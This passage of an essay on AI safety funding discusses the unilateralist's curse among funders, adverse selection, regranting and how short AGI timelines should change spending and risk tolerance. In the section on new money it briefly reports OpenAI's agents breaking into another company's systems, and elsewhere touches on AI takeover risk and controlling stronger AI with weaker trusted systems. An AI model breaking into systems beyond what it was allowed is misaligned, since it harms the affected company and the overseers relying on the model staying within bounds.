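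Funders can also adjust without talking to one another. A funder's decision to pay matters only if all the others refuse, so it should consider what the project is probably worth if everyone else thought it a bad idea. Suppose the true values of projects and the errors in funders' estimates both average zero, each with a standard deviation of 10 units. A lone funder should back any project it estimates to be worth more than zero. If two funders could each pay, both should require an estimate of at least 5.4 units, and if four could, each should require at least 10. A risk-neutral funder would also use these higher thresholds, because they correct for error, as the remedy for the optimizer's curse does, and give no extra weight to harm.

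*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people often mistake the curse for a flaw in collective action that affects every group, even one whose members reason this way. However, the calculation requires each funder to guess how many others could pay and to trust them to adjust too. A single funder who ignores it still has a 10% chance of backing the harmful project.

In the last approach, funders keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. If each of five funders has an independent 10% chance of error, a majority would wrongly support a harmful project only 0.9% of the time. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists used a related method when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. A conference at Asilomar the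 next year produced guidelines.

A vote among funders could still be biased towards funding a project. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means leaves out many sceptics. Similarly, people who think AI safety work does harm rarely set up funds to support it.

### What a late funder sees

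Applicants often approach funders one after another, so a late funder mostly sees projects that others declined. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose 75 of 100 projects would do good and 25 would do harm, and each funder backs 60% of the good projects it sees and 10% of the harmful ones. Harmful projects make up 25% of what the first funder sees, 43% of what the second sees, and 79% of what the fourth sees.

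If money is short and each funder can back only 20% of the good projects, the fourth funder's share of harmful projects is just 32%. A refusal is therefore a stronger warning when earlier funders had enough money and staff to back most of the good projects they saw. In 2026, when funders are short of staff, a project may lack money because nobody has looked at it. 80,000 Hours calls adverse selection "a real problem" and says part of a grantmaker's job is to work out whether others turned down a proposal for good reasons.

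In 2023 a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund published nine anonymised examples of projects, many of which other funders or private donors later supported. In one, an academic had presented a common line of research as new. Another application used many fashionable terms, but the fund's managers couldn't distinguish the work from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Another grantmaker had warned the fund about one applicant's competence in a sensitive field, and there was credible evidence that some applicants had plagiarised, faked data or mistreated colleagues. Several donors had also funded projects because they felt sure the fund would support them, though it had already rejected some of those projects.

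These cases show that a refusal can rest on facts a later funder doesn't know. They don't show how often this happens, because the grantmaker chose them partly to illustrate the risk of harm and said that most refusals are due to poor value for money. The grantmaker reported how the worries turned out in only one case. Another funder had paid for that project, apparently without the same checks, and as far as the grantmaker could tell, none of the worries came true. Measuring how reliable such refusals are would require following a random sample of refused projects that other funders supported.

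### The case for many independent funders

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. If a large funder's warning is enough to stop every other funder from supporting a project, that funder in effect decides for the whole field, and nobody finds out when it is wrong. Grantees who can get money from only one funder may also be afraid to criticise it. Large funders make serious mistakes, and people still argue about whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was one.

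Woods added in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* that small donors would give anyway, and that a shared pool of applications offers them better choices and might reveal dangers that the big funders had missed. The blogger thezvi, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, makes a similar complaint about large organisations that distribute donors' money. He expects them to prefer safe, conventional choices, to worry about adverse selection, and to make the same mistakes as each other.

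When any funder can block a project, adding funders makes it more likely that a good project will be blocked by mistake. If each of five funders independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good project harmful, at least one will block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem that arises when any funder can go ahead alone, except that good projects are blocked instead of harmful ones being funded. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

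Progress has often depended on people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought a leak would do no good. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also concede that where people already defer too much, the unilateralist's curse may bring them closer to the right amount of independent action. How far funders should conform therefore depends on whether they are already too timid or too reckless.

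### When more funders help

When more funders judge a project, it is more likely that at least one will back it, whether the project is good or bad. Suppose that out of 100 projects, 75 would each do one unit of good and 25 would do harm. Each funder independently backs half of the good projects and 10% of the harmful ones, and a project goes ahead if anyone backs it. The last two columns show the total expected impact of the projects that go ahead, before subtracting their cost.

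| Independent funders | Good projects that go ahead | Harmful projects that go ahead | Impact if each harmful project does 1 unit of harm | Impact if each does 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 35 | 25 |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 62 | 21 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 50 | −49 |

Most of the benefit of adding funders comes from the first few. Five funders find nearly all the good projects, so the next 45 mainly add harmful ones. If a harmful project does five times as much damage as a good one does good, a single funder is better than five.

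The damage also matters less if someone can repair it. If one funder pays for a bad training course, another can pay for a better one, and the first funder loses some money and a year. But no later grant can recall a published method for making a dangerous pathogen. Bostrom and colleagues say that the unilateralist's curse remains in a milder form when people can undo a project, because undoing it wastes resources and they may notice the harm late.

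One commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's examples thought the best projects were much better than the worst were bad. If one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good and four do 100 units of harm each, funding all of them does a net 600 units of good. If two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding all of them does a net 1,000 units of harm. Nobody knows which pattern AI safety follows, and it probably differs between kinds of work. Stipends for students look more like the first case, and political campaigns could look like the second.

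### Telling other funders about a refusal

The simplest remedy would be for funders to tell one another which projects they rejected and why, but grantmakers have little to gain from saying that a project is harmful. They would need to do more research to be confident, and the criticism is often personal. For instance, the idea may be good, but the applicant may be untrustworthy or likely to botch it so badly that nobody can try again. The more funders read such a comment, the more likely it is to reach the applicant, who may hold it against the grantmaker who wrote it. Grantmakers may also have promised to keep the evidence private, and good applicants might avoid a fund that shares criticism of its applicants.

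Shared refusals can also mislead funders. If a second funder refuses a project only because the first did, a third sees two refusals that reflect only one judgement. Funders can reduce this problem by recording their own estimates before they read anyone else's.

In the 2023 discussion, the cautious commenter suggested a private register instead of an open one. A trusted third party would know which proposals the funders had refused. If a funder asked about one of them, the third party would put that funder in touch with those who had turned it down. This would keep sensitive details private and avoid advertising risky projects to funders who might like them. But it would protect only funders who ask, and the funder most likely to back a harmful project may also be the least likely to ask.

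Another participant proposed that three randomly chosen reviewers screen each application, and that the network not circulate it if all three thought it harmful. If each reviewer recognises a harmful project 90% of the time, the panel stops 73% of harmful projects. The chance that at least one of five funders backs a harmful project would then fall from 41% to about 11%. If each reviewer also misjudges a good project 10% of the time, the panel wrongly stops 0.1% of good projects, compared with 27% if any one reviewer could stop a project. These figures assume that reviewers' errors are unrelated, so reviewers with the same background would do worse.

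The participant also described a weaker version in which funders anonymously rate each application as helpful or harmful, or decline to say. The network removes an application once a majority of funders seems likely to think it harmful. This version requires less of each grantmaker, but an enthusiastic funder may fund the project before enough ratings come in.

### Regranting

Under regranting, a large donor gives other people budgets to spend on their own judgement. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors on its platform have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. Akash thought FTX's regrantors had reached some of the people who never think to apply. Regranting therefore helps most with missed opportunities. It does not by itself reduce the curse, because it increases the number of people who can act alone.

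Regranting can also distort friendships. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) reports hearing of groups of friends performing for regrantors, and of a regrantor who gave money to people they found attractive. FTX had kept its regrantors' names private to avoid such distortions, while Manifund names its regrantors. Austin Chen, commenting on the post, doubted that FTX's privacy had worked, but still thought the major errors of that period were failures to act rather than bad grants. Young's stories are second-hand, and neither Young nor Chen gave figures.

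### From evaluators' judgements to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has several evaluators judge the same applications. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists twelve evaluators in three groups, all advising one funder, Jaan Tallinn. For each organisation, each evaluator enters a curve showing how the value of another dollar changes as the grant grows, and software simulates the resulting grants. In an earlier round, according to the fund, evaluators then voted on which topics to discuss and revised their figures until the last meeting. Funders enter similar curves for how much money to entrust to each evaluator, and in that earlier round they could make final adjustments.

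Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and helped develop this software, opened a version to other funders in 2026. Habryka (2026) explains how it works in *Lightcone Commons*. Evaluators rank projects and give money to the best one until the next dollar would do as much good in the second, and so on. Funders do the same for evaluators, and can also choose projects directly. When two people want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

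Suppose funders entrust $300,000 to one evaluator, Mara, and $100,000 to another, Owen. Both rank the same research group first, but Mara thinks it should receive up to $150,000 in total and Owen thinks it should receive up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so Mara pays $75,000 and Owen pays $25,000. Mara then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

| Project | Mara's view | Owen's view | Mara's money | Owen's money |
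|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | First choice | First choice | $125,000 | $25,000 |
| Training course | Second choice | Not interested | $175,000 | $0 |
| Public campaign | Expects it to do harm | Second choice | $0 | $75,000 |

Mara cannot stop the campaign, because Habryka deliberately gave funders no way to block each other's grants. She expects the campaign to do harm, but the direct effect is the same as if she were indifferent, because the least she can give it is nothing. Sharing the cost of the research group even makes the campaign possible, because Owen would otherwise have spent his whole budget on the group.

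Mara can still try to persuade people. Evaluators choose who sees their reasoning, and the platform encourages them to show it to everyone. Funders can read almost all of this reasoning before they commit any money, so Mara's warning might lead them to entrust less to Owen. If one funder changes its plan, the others can change theirs too. The round ends only when all of them approve their own grants. They then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons bars any funder that misses the deadline.

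This makes Lightcone Commons better at preventing harmful grants caused by ignorance than those caused by disagreement. A funder who lacks information may learn what others know, but one who has read the warnings and disagrees can still fund the project. Evaluators earn 2% of the grants made through them, so Mara earns nothing directly by talking Owen out of the campaign. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the only funder could refuse a grant that worried him, but others would have found it harder to correct his mistakes.

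The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process has also struggled with the number of applications. thezvi, who has been an evaluator four times, reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications and that evaluators were asked for about 30 hours of work. That is less than nine minutes per application, though he spent far longer. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications outside their expertise. This should improve each judgement, but it leaves fewer people to notice a danger that the specialists have missed.

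For urgent projects, Lightcone Commons lets a funder give chosen people a budget they can spend immediately. If one of them pays a project $10,000 and the next round allocates it at least that much, the first $10,000 goes back into that person's budget. This rewards people for finding good projects early. But if the round gives a project nothing, the person normally loses the same amount whether the project was useless or harmful. The funder can guard against harm by reviewing these grants before they go out, though this delays them somewhat.

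Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants by November 2026. Habryka had expected the round to distribute $15–25 million, about 2% of what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI safety that year.

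## Do short timelines mean funders should accept less impact per dollar?

A funder that expects AI to transform the world in five years has much less time to use its money than one that expects this in twenty. If money left over afterwards can do little good, the first funder should spend faster. Each year, it will then run out of its best options sooner and have to accept less impact from the last dollar it spends.

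### Dividing the money by the time left

Suppose a fund has $10 billion, earns nothing on it, and does good each year in proportion to the square root of what it spends that year. With 20 years left, its best plan is to spend $0.5 billion a year. With 5 years left, its best plan is to spend $2 billion a year. Spending four times as much doubles the good done each year but halves the return on the last dollar, so if the fund previously required at least 10 units of good per million dollars, it should now accept 5. If it kept spending $0.5 billion a year, it would do half as much good over the five years and end with $7.5 billion it could no longer use to do good.

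How far the bar falls depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of money adds the same amount of good, the bar falls to a quarter of its old level. With an endless supply of equally good projects, it wouldn't fall at all. Investment income makes the fall smaller. With a real return of 5%, the fund could spend about $0.8 billion a year for 20 years or $2.3 billion a year for 5, and the last dollar would do 41% less good over the shorter period.

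In the 2023 discussion, Thomas Larsen similarly argued that if the effective altruism community had $10 billion and ten years, it could reasonably spend $1 billion a year. Larsen guessed that it was spending $100–200 million a year, a rate at which the money would last 50 to 100 years. On the square-root assumption, raising spending to $1 billion a year would cut the return on the last dollar by 55–68%.

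The $10 billion seems to have been the community's money for every cause, so spending it all on AI would have taken it from the others. Lowering the bar was only one of Larsen's five suggestions. The rest included a new organisation to test AI models, a new regranting programme, and pay of about $150,000 a year for independent alignment researchers, so that they could spend money to save time. Some of these might have met the old bar, but paying the same researchers more means accepting less research per dollar to get more of it sooner.

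### Models of how fast to spend

Simple division assumes that the funder knows the date and that leftover money is worthless. Michael Dickens, who writes in detail about his own giving, dropped both assumptions in a model he published in 2021. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much of their money to spend on safety research, and invest the rest. They don't know when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If they haven't done enough research by the time it arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, they can spend the remaining money on other good things.

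| Median date for AGI | Best spending rate in Dickens's model |
|---|---|
| A decade away | 5% of the money a year for ten years, then 1–2% if AGI hasn't arrived |
| Around 2050 | At most 3% a year |
| A century away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines mean faster spending here too, but the rates are low. For a $10 billion fund, a 5% rate is $0.5 billion a year, the same as dividing the fund evenly over 20 years.

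Much of the restraint comes from how Dickens valued money left over after AGI. He made its value logarithmic, so halving what remains always loses the same amount of value, and spending the last dollar would be infinitely bad. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the best plan spent a much larger share each decade, in some conditions all of it. A foundation that exists to prevent catastrophe should probably plan on something closer to the draft, unless it has another good use for the money in a world with safe AGI.

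Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model in 2022. In it, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and spends it on research and on influence over AI developers. The funder's only goal is to raise the probability that AGI goes well. As preparations increase, that probability rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

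| Median date for AGI | If safety is easy | If safety is of medium difficulty | If safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | Under 10% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | Under 10% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year. With a median date of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best plan did 39% better on the model's measure of success than spending 4% a year indefinitely. With a median of 2050, the best plan did only 12% better, so spending too slowly reduces success more when time is short.

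The high rates result partly from assuming that the money itself grows fast, by 20% a year at first and 8.5% in the long run. A funder can spend 20% a year from a fund that grows by 20% without shrinking it. But the model also assumes steeply diminishing returns. Doubling spending on research speeds it up by only 23%, and doubling spending on influence increases it by only 15%. If the funder quadruples its spending, the return on the last dollar falls to 38% of its old level for research and 33% for influence. Under the model's best plan, funders therefore accept far less impact per dollar than they did in 2022.

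Short timelines don't always mean a funder should spend faster. If safety is hard and the funder is still on the flat part of the S-curve, anything it can afford before 2030 may do little. It may do better to save in case AGI comes later, when it could reach the steep part. A richer funder should spend a larger share of its money than a poorer one, because it can reach the steep part sooner. AI safety has far more money in 2026 than in 2022, which on this model is a reason to spend faster regardless of how timelines have changed.

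Philip Trammell, the economist who favours caution with altruists' investments, thought this approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. But he found mistakes he considered large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, Cook and Corlouer allowed for a "fire alarm", a moment when funders learn that AGI is close and can spend heavily. Trammell noticed that the value of spending after the alarm depended on whether one counted the money in dollars or in millions of dollars.

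Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after the alarm, so this error shouldn't affect them. The results about the alarm are still in doubt. In one of these, a funder that could spend 10% of its money in the six months after an alarm did 36% better than one with no alarm. For a $10 billion fund, that would mean spending $1 billion in six months, about as much as Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI safety in all of 2026.

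Trammell's other objection was that a funder with only part of the budget has to predict what the others will do. Suppose the others will spend $2 billion this year and $0.5 billion next year. Under the square-root assumption, a small funder's dollar does twice as much good next year, so it should wait, however short its timelines, as long as next year is still early enough. If several funders wait for this reason, next year's total rises and the advantage of waiting shrinks. Cook thought AI safety funders had similar enough goals to be treated as a single funder. This seems less true in 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation and the staff of AI companies are becoming large donors.

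One reader of the 2022 model felt that some part of it had to be wrong, because lowering the funding bar far enough to spend at these rates would clearly be a terrible idea. In the exchange that followed, the suspect part was the assumption that a slightly less useful project is always available. Funders might already have paid for everything that looked good. The next dollar would then do nothing or cause harm, and no timeline could justify spending it.

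### How soon, and how sure?

Some forecasters now expect AI to arrive much sooner than in Cook and Corlouer's shortest timeline, which had a median of 2030. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The forecasters in it all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows AI down. Jurkovic mainly cites an assessment by METR, which evaluates AI models, of how far AI has automated research inside Anthropic.

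Forecasts at the other end come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026. The institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median answers of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

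The difference in milestones doesn't explain the gap, since beating top experts at virtually all tasks seems at least as hard as what the panel considered. The panel answered before METR's assessment came out, and some members may since have shifted to earlier dates. The April review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that several independent methods had shown forecasts moving earlier and the range of estimates narrowing. Even so, a funder in late 2026 can find serious forecasters whose dates are about two decades apart.

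A funder in this position should not pick the forecast it finds most convincing and plan as though it were certain. Suppose the $10 billion fund thinks it has either 5 years or 20. Work done in the first five years helps in both cases, while later work helps only if the longer timeline is true. The fund should weight each timeline by its probability multiplied by its leverage, the good that money does if that timeline is true. If w is the longer timeline's share of the total weight, the best rate for the first five years, in billions of dollars a year, is

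yearly spending = 10 ÷ (5 + 15w²)

| Chance of the 5-year timeline | Leverage | Yearly spending for the first five years | Return on the last dollar, compared with a certain 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $0.50 billion | 100% |
| 10% | Equal | $0.58 billion | 93% |
| 50% | Twice as high on the 20-year timeline | $0.86 billion | 76% |
| 50% | Equal | $1.14 billion | 66% |
| 50% | Twice as high on the 5-year timeline | $1.50 billion | 58% |
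| 100% | – | $2.00 billion | 50% |

A small chance of a short timeline hardly changes the bar, while an even chance lowers it by about a third. The fund should still save some money unless it is certain that time is short. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that one year is left and a 50% chance that 20 years are left, a view near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. With equal leverage, it should spend about $1.7 billion in the first year and keep the other $8.3 billion.

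### Where money has the most leverage

People who focus on short timelines often argue that they offer more leverage, because few others have time to help and the risk is higher. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a short timeline with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a 75% chance of a long one with a 2% risk. The short timeline then accounts for 77% of the total risk. But money can't always reduce the risk on a dangerous timeline. If catastrophe is almost certain on a short timeline whatever anyone does, a funder may achieve more by preparing for a longer one.

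Forethought's January 2026 research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. More time lets the field grow and understand the problem better. It also gives governments and other donors a chance to notice the danger, so there may be less left for any one funder to do.

The note also considers how good the future would be if AI did not take over, which people usually leave out. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group would seize power anyway, or if people would hastily lock in bad values. The two people who made the estimates multiplied together the chances of avoiding several such failures. One got 21% for the 2027 timeline and 27% for 2035, and the other got 4.4% and 6.8%. On their figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more if AI automates its own research in 2035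 rather than 2027. Both rated 2045 below 2035, mainly because they thought authoritarian governments would have more influence by then.

If a funder could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline, it would therefore need to cut the risk by at least 1.3 or 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to have more leverage there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work at once plausibly meet this condition. It doubts that funders do, because new projects and new researchers could hardly absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. A slower transition might also give funders a long time to pay for safety research done by AI systems, which would be much easier to expand than a human workforce. Forethought concludes that funders who want to prevent a takeover should focus on timelines closer to 2035.

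Funders have to combine leverage with probability, which the note sets aside. Suppose a funder's money would cut takeover risk by twice as much on the 2035 timeline as on the 2027 one. Multiplying this by the note's figures gives the 2035 timeline 2.6 to 3.1 times the leverage of the 2027 one. The funder should then give more weight to 2027 only if it thinks that date is about three times as likely as 2035. Someone who shares Jurkovic's view might well think so, but a typical member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would not.

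The estimates are fragile. The note, which Forethought calls rough, says the shortest timeline could easily have been rated the most valuable on another day. Its argument about spending also applies mainly to the field's total. Five million dollars is easy to spend in a year, so a small funder with its own contacts may find uses for it that would make no difference to a fund with billions. The argument still seems sound for the largest funders. The square-root curve leaves out the fact that the return on a dollar depends on how fast spending grows as well as on how much the funder spends. A field that goes from $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year overnight will get less for the money than one that takes five years to do it.

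A funder can plan different grants around different timelines. It can often pay for urgent work now and turn to slower work later if AI takes longer than it feared. But training researchers and negotiating international agreements take years however much money is available, so a funder that delays them may start too late for 2035 as well.

These delays also mean that a lower bar doesn't make every grant easier to get. Suppose the $10 billion fund's bar would be 8 units per million dollars if it were certain of 20 years. At even odds and equal leverage, the bar falls to 5.3. A training programme that would do 10 units per million, but only after five years, passes the old bar. It fails the new one, because there is an even chance that its results come too late, which reduces its expected value to 5 units per million. An advocacy project that would do 6 units per million this year is still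 worth 6, so it now passes.

Jurkovic goes further and thinks most people doing non-technical work on AI safety are following plans that are unlikely to pay off in the next 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic argues that they should probably press AI companies or California's government to pause or sharply slow development, or lobby in Washington if a much more serious AI incident occurs. That advice depends on the short forecast being right. A milder case for early work holds on any timeline, because safety knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. Gan (2026) makes this point about computing power inside an AI company in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

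### New money, and money in AI shares

A funder's bar also depends on how much money will arrive later. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The figure covers all causes, and Berger made it conditional on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has since done.

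If a funder believes such a projection, it should spend what it has sooner. Suppose the $10 billion fund has five years left and expects another $10 billion after three. Without the new money, it would spend $2 billion a year. With it, the fund should spend $3.3 billion a year for the first three years and $5 billion a year for the last two. The return on the last dollar in the early years is then 23% lower than it would have been without the new money. It is still higher than in the last two years, so the fund would borrow against the new money if it could.

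The new money may not come. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that existing funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

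A crash would hurt grantees that the field relies on to check the companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood Research. According to Stan, Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. He argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their share prices.

Suppose the $10 billion fund holds only AI shares and plans to spend $2 billion a year for five years. An 80% crash leaves it with $2 billion. If the crash also means AI has stalled and the fund now has 20 years, it can spend only $100 million a year, a twentieth of what it had planned. Many of its grantees would have to close. On the square-root assumption, its last dollar would produce about 4.5 times as much work as under the original plan.

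A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might be fine, because funding is worth much less in a world where AI has crashed. On these numbers, that would be true only if each piece of safety work mattered less than 22% as much as it did before. That could happen if a stall made catastrophe very unlikely, but a funder who isn't sure of that should keep some money outside AI.

The risk of a crash is a reason to sell shares, but not in itself a reason to accept weaker grants, because a funder can keep the cash from the sale. However, Tallinn sees an advantage in holding AI shares because they should rise when safety work is most urgent, and selling would give that up.

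### If staff time is the limit

Lowering the bar achieves little if nobody has time to find and assess the extra projects. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers worked on AI safety worldwide, or 70 to 90 including managers, advisers and people in related roles. Hazell had low confidence in these figures, which took 20 minutes to put together. If the full-time grantmakers direct $1 billion a year, each directs an average of $17–33 million. Hazell spent about a third of working hours on other tasks, such as advising grantees. If that share is typical and grantmakers work 2,000 hours a year, they direct $12,500–25,000 for each hour they spend on grants.

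In an online exchange about Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), one participant argued that a large funder should already have evened out its returns over time. If money did more good in 2025 than it would in 2029, the funder should have moved some spending from 2029 to 2025, so anyone who thinks grants are worth more now is implying that the funder has made a mistake. Another replied that the funder seemed to be short of staff, so outsiders who could find good grants might well do more with their money now than later. A funder that is short of staff may be unable to spend faster even when it knows it should.

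There is some direct evidence of this. Hazell regularly saw proposals at Coefficient that were plausibly above the bar fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. But Hazell was encouraging readers to become grantmakers, and didn't say how many proposals there were or how they would have fared in a full review. By early 2025, Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker for technical safety at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its spending. But when the organisation looked into what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. More grantmakers would help with that too, by recruiting founders and suggesting projects, but lowering the bar for existing applications would mostly add projects that are less than excellent.

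A funder with more money than time can accept less impact per dollar or check each grant less carefully. To compare the two, suppose a grantmaker has 1,500 hours and more applications than it can review. Each project costs $1 million. Half would do 10 units of good and half would do nothing. A full review takes 50 hours and is right 90% of the time, while a quick review takes 25 hours and is right 80% of the time.

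| | Full reviews | Quick reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Applications reviewed | 30 | 60 |
| Grants made | 15 | 30 |
| Useful projects funded, on average | 13.5 | 24 |
| Total good | 135 | 240 |
| Good per million dollars | 9 | 8 |

If the funder cuts its bar from 8 units per million dollars to 6 but keeps doing full reviews, it makes the same 15 grants as before, because a project that passes a full review is worth 9 units in expectation and one that fails is worth 1. If it switches to quick reviews, it spends another $15 million and does another 105 units of good, or 7 per million. This extra spending meets a bar of 6 but not 8, so the lower bar justifies quicker reviews.

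If the bar fell below 5, even an application that nobody had read would be worth funding, because the average project does 5 units of good. This assumes that bad projects are useless rather than harmful, and that applicants don't notice that the funder has stopped checking. If each bad project did 10 units of harm, quick reviews would add only 4 units per million dollars, and the funder should keep doing full reviews at a bar of 6. Real projects also vary more than these do, so a lower bar would let through some that had narrowly failed a full review, and funding those would take little extra time because the funder has already reviewed them.

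Some ways to save time don't require worse decisions. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he first looks for the information that would let him reject a proposal fastest, which leaves more time for the strongest ones. Funders can also give more to groups they already know well. On the square-root assumption, raising a grant from $1 million to $2 million adds 41% as much good as the first million did, and assessing the increase may take only a few hours. When staff are scarcer than money, that can be a better choice than a new project that does twice as much good per dollar but takes 50 hours to assess. Larsen's proposals for higher salaries and bigger grants to existing organisations would also save staff time.

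One remedy is to hire more grantmakers. Hazell thinks this would also bring in more money, because donors give more readily when someone can find and check good projects for them. But 80,000 Hours reports that there are few ways to train for the job and that funders struggle to find people they trust with millions of dollars. If it takes a year to recruit and train someone, a funder who expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 will get little from new staff, and should rely on quicker reviews and larger grants to groups it knows. A funder who gives more weight to 2035 should start hiring now, because new staff could work for most of the remaining time.

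## Do short timelines mean funders should accept more risk of harm?

A lower funding bar already lets a funder accept slightly more risk of harm. Some people, including one commenter in the 2023 discussion, go further and argue that funders should worry less about doing damage when disaster is likely and close, because there is little left to lose.

The argument assumes both that the risk is high and that time is short, but either can be true without the other. Someone might expect transformative AI in two years and think it will probably be safe, or expect it in thirty and think it will probably be catastrophic. Forethought thinks an AI takeover is probably more likely on shorter timelines, because a fast transition gives institutions less time to react and makes it harder to use weaker, trusted AI systems to control stronger ones. But AI that arrives soon is also more likely to come from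 today's methods, and Forethought notes that today's models may be unusually easy to train to respect human values because they learn from human writing.

### When catastrophe is likely

Suppose a project will either double or halve the odds of a good outcome, where the odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If catastrophe is 80% likely, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Doubling them to 0.5 gives a 33.3% chance of a good outcome, and halving them to 0.125 gives 11.1%.

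| Chance of catastrophe | Gain if the odds double | Loss if the odds halve | Chance of helping needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.3 points | 8.9 points | 40% |
| 50% | 16.7 points | 16.7 points | 50% |
| 20% | 8.9 points | 13.3 points | 60% |

A pessimistic funder could therefore back a project that is more likely to harm than to help, while an optimistic funder should be stricter. If only two outcomes are possible, risk aversion about outcomes doesn't change how much risk of harm either should accept, because cautious and bold funders both want the highest chance of the good outcome.

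However, hardly any grant could double humanity's odds of survival. If a project would multiply or divide the odds by 1.01, it breaks even with a 49.9% chance of helping when catastrophe is 80% likely, and a 50.1% chance when catastrophe is 20% likely. The 40% figure applies to an ordinary grant only if it has a small chance of a very large effect. For example, a campaign might have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a political shift that doubles or halves the odds.

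The effects may not be symmetric in odds either. Suppose a good outcome requires both a strict law, which has a 50% chance of passing, and a technical method for making AI safe, which has a 40% chance of working. The chance of a good outcome is then 20%. A campaign that would move the law's chances up to 70% or down to 30% would raise or lower the chance of a good outcome by 8 percentage points, so it needs a 50% chance of helping to break even. If a backlash would instead cut the law's chances to 10%, the loss would be 16 points and the campaign would need a 67% chance of helping. The risk of catastrophe before the campaign is 80% in both cases, so a high risk does not by itself justify a risky grant.

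There is little to lose only when catastrophe is almost certain. If a good outcome has a 1% chance, a project that fails can lower that chance by at most one percentage point. Even if failure would remove that whole point, a project that would add five points if it succeeded breaks even at a 17% chance of success. But if the true chance of a good outcome is 20% and failure would remove all of it, the same project needs an 80% chance of success to break even. A funder would have to be very sure of its pessimism to rely on the 17% figure.

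### Does a bad default make most changes good?

A high chance of disaster doesn't by itself justify funding a wide range of projects. The cautious commenter in the 2023 discussion imagined someone arguing that it does, because there must be more ways to improve a world heading for disaster than to harm it. But a random change helps on average only if the alternatives are better on average than the default. If an illness kills 80% of patients, for example, a drug taken at random from the pharmacy will rarely cure one, and it might kill someone who would have recovered.

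The remaining chance of a good outcome may also depend on work that a risky project could damage. The commenter thought that expert work on safety standards and on controlling access to computing power was on track to be quite good. Suppose 15 of the 20 percentage points depend on that work. A project with a 10% chance of wrecking it would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 1.5 points in expectation. If success would add 5 points, the project needs a 30% chance of success to offset that loss.

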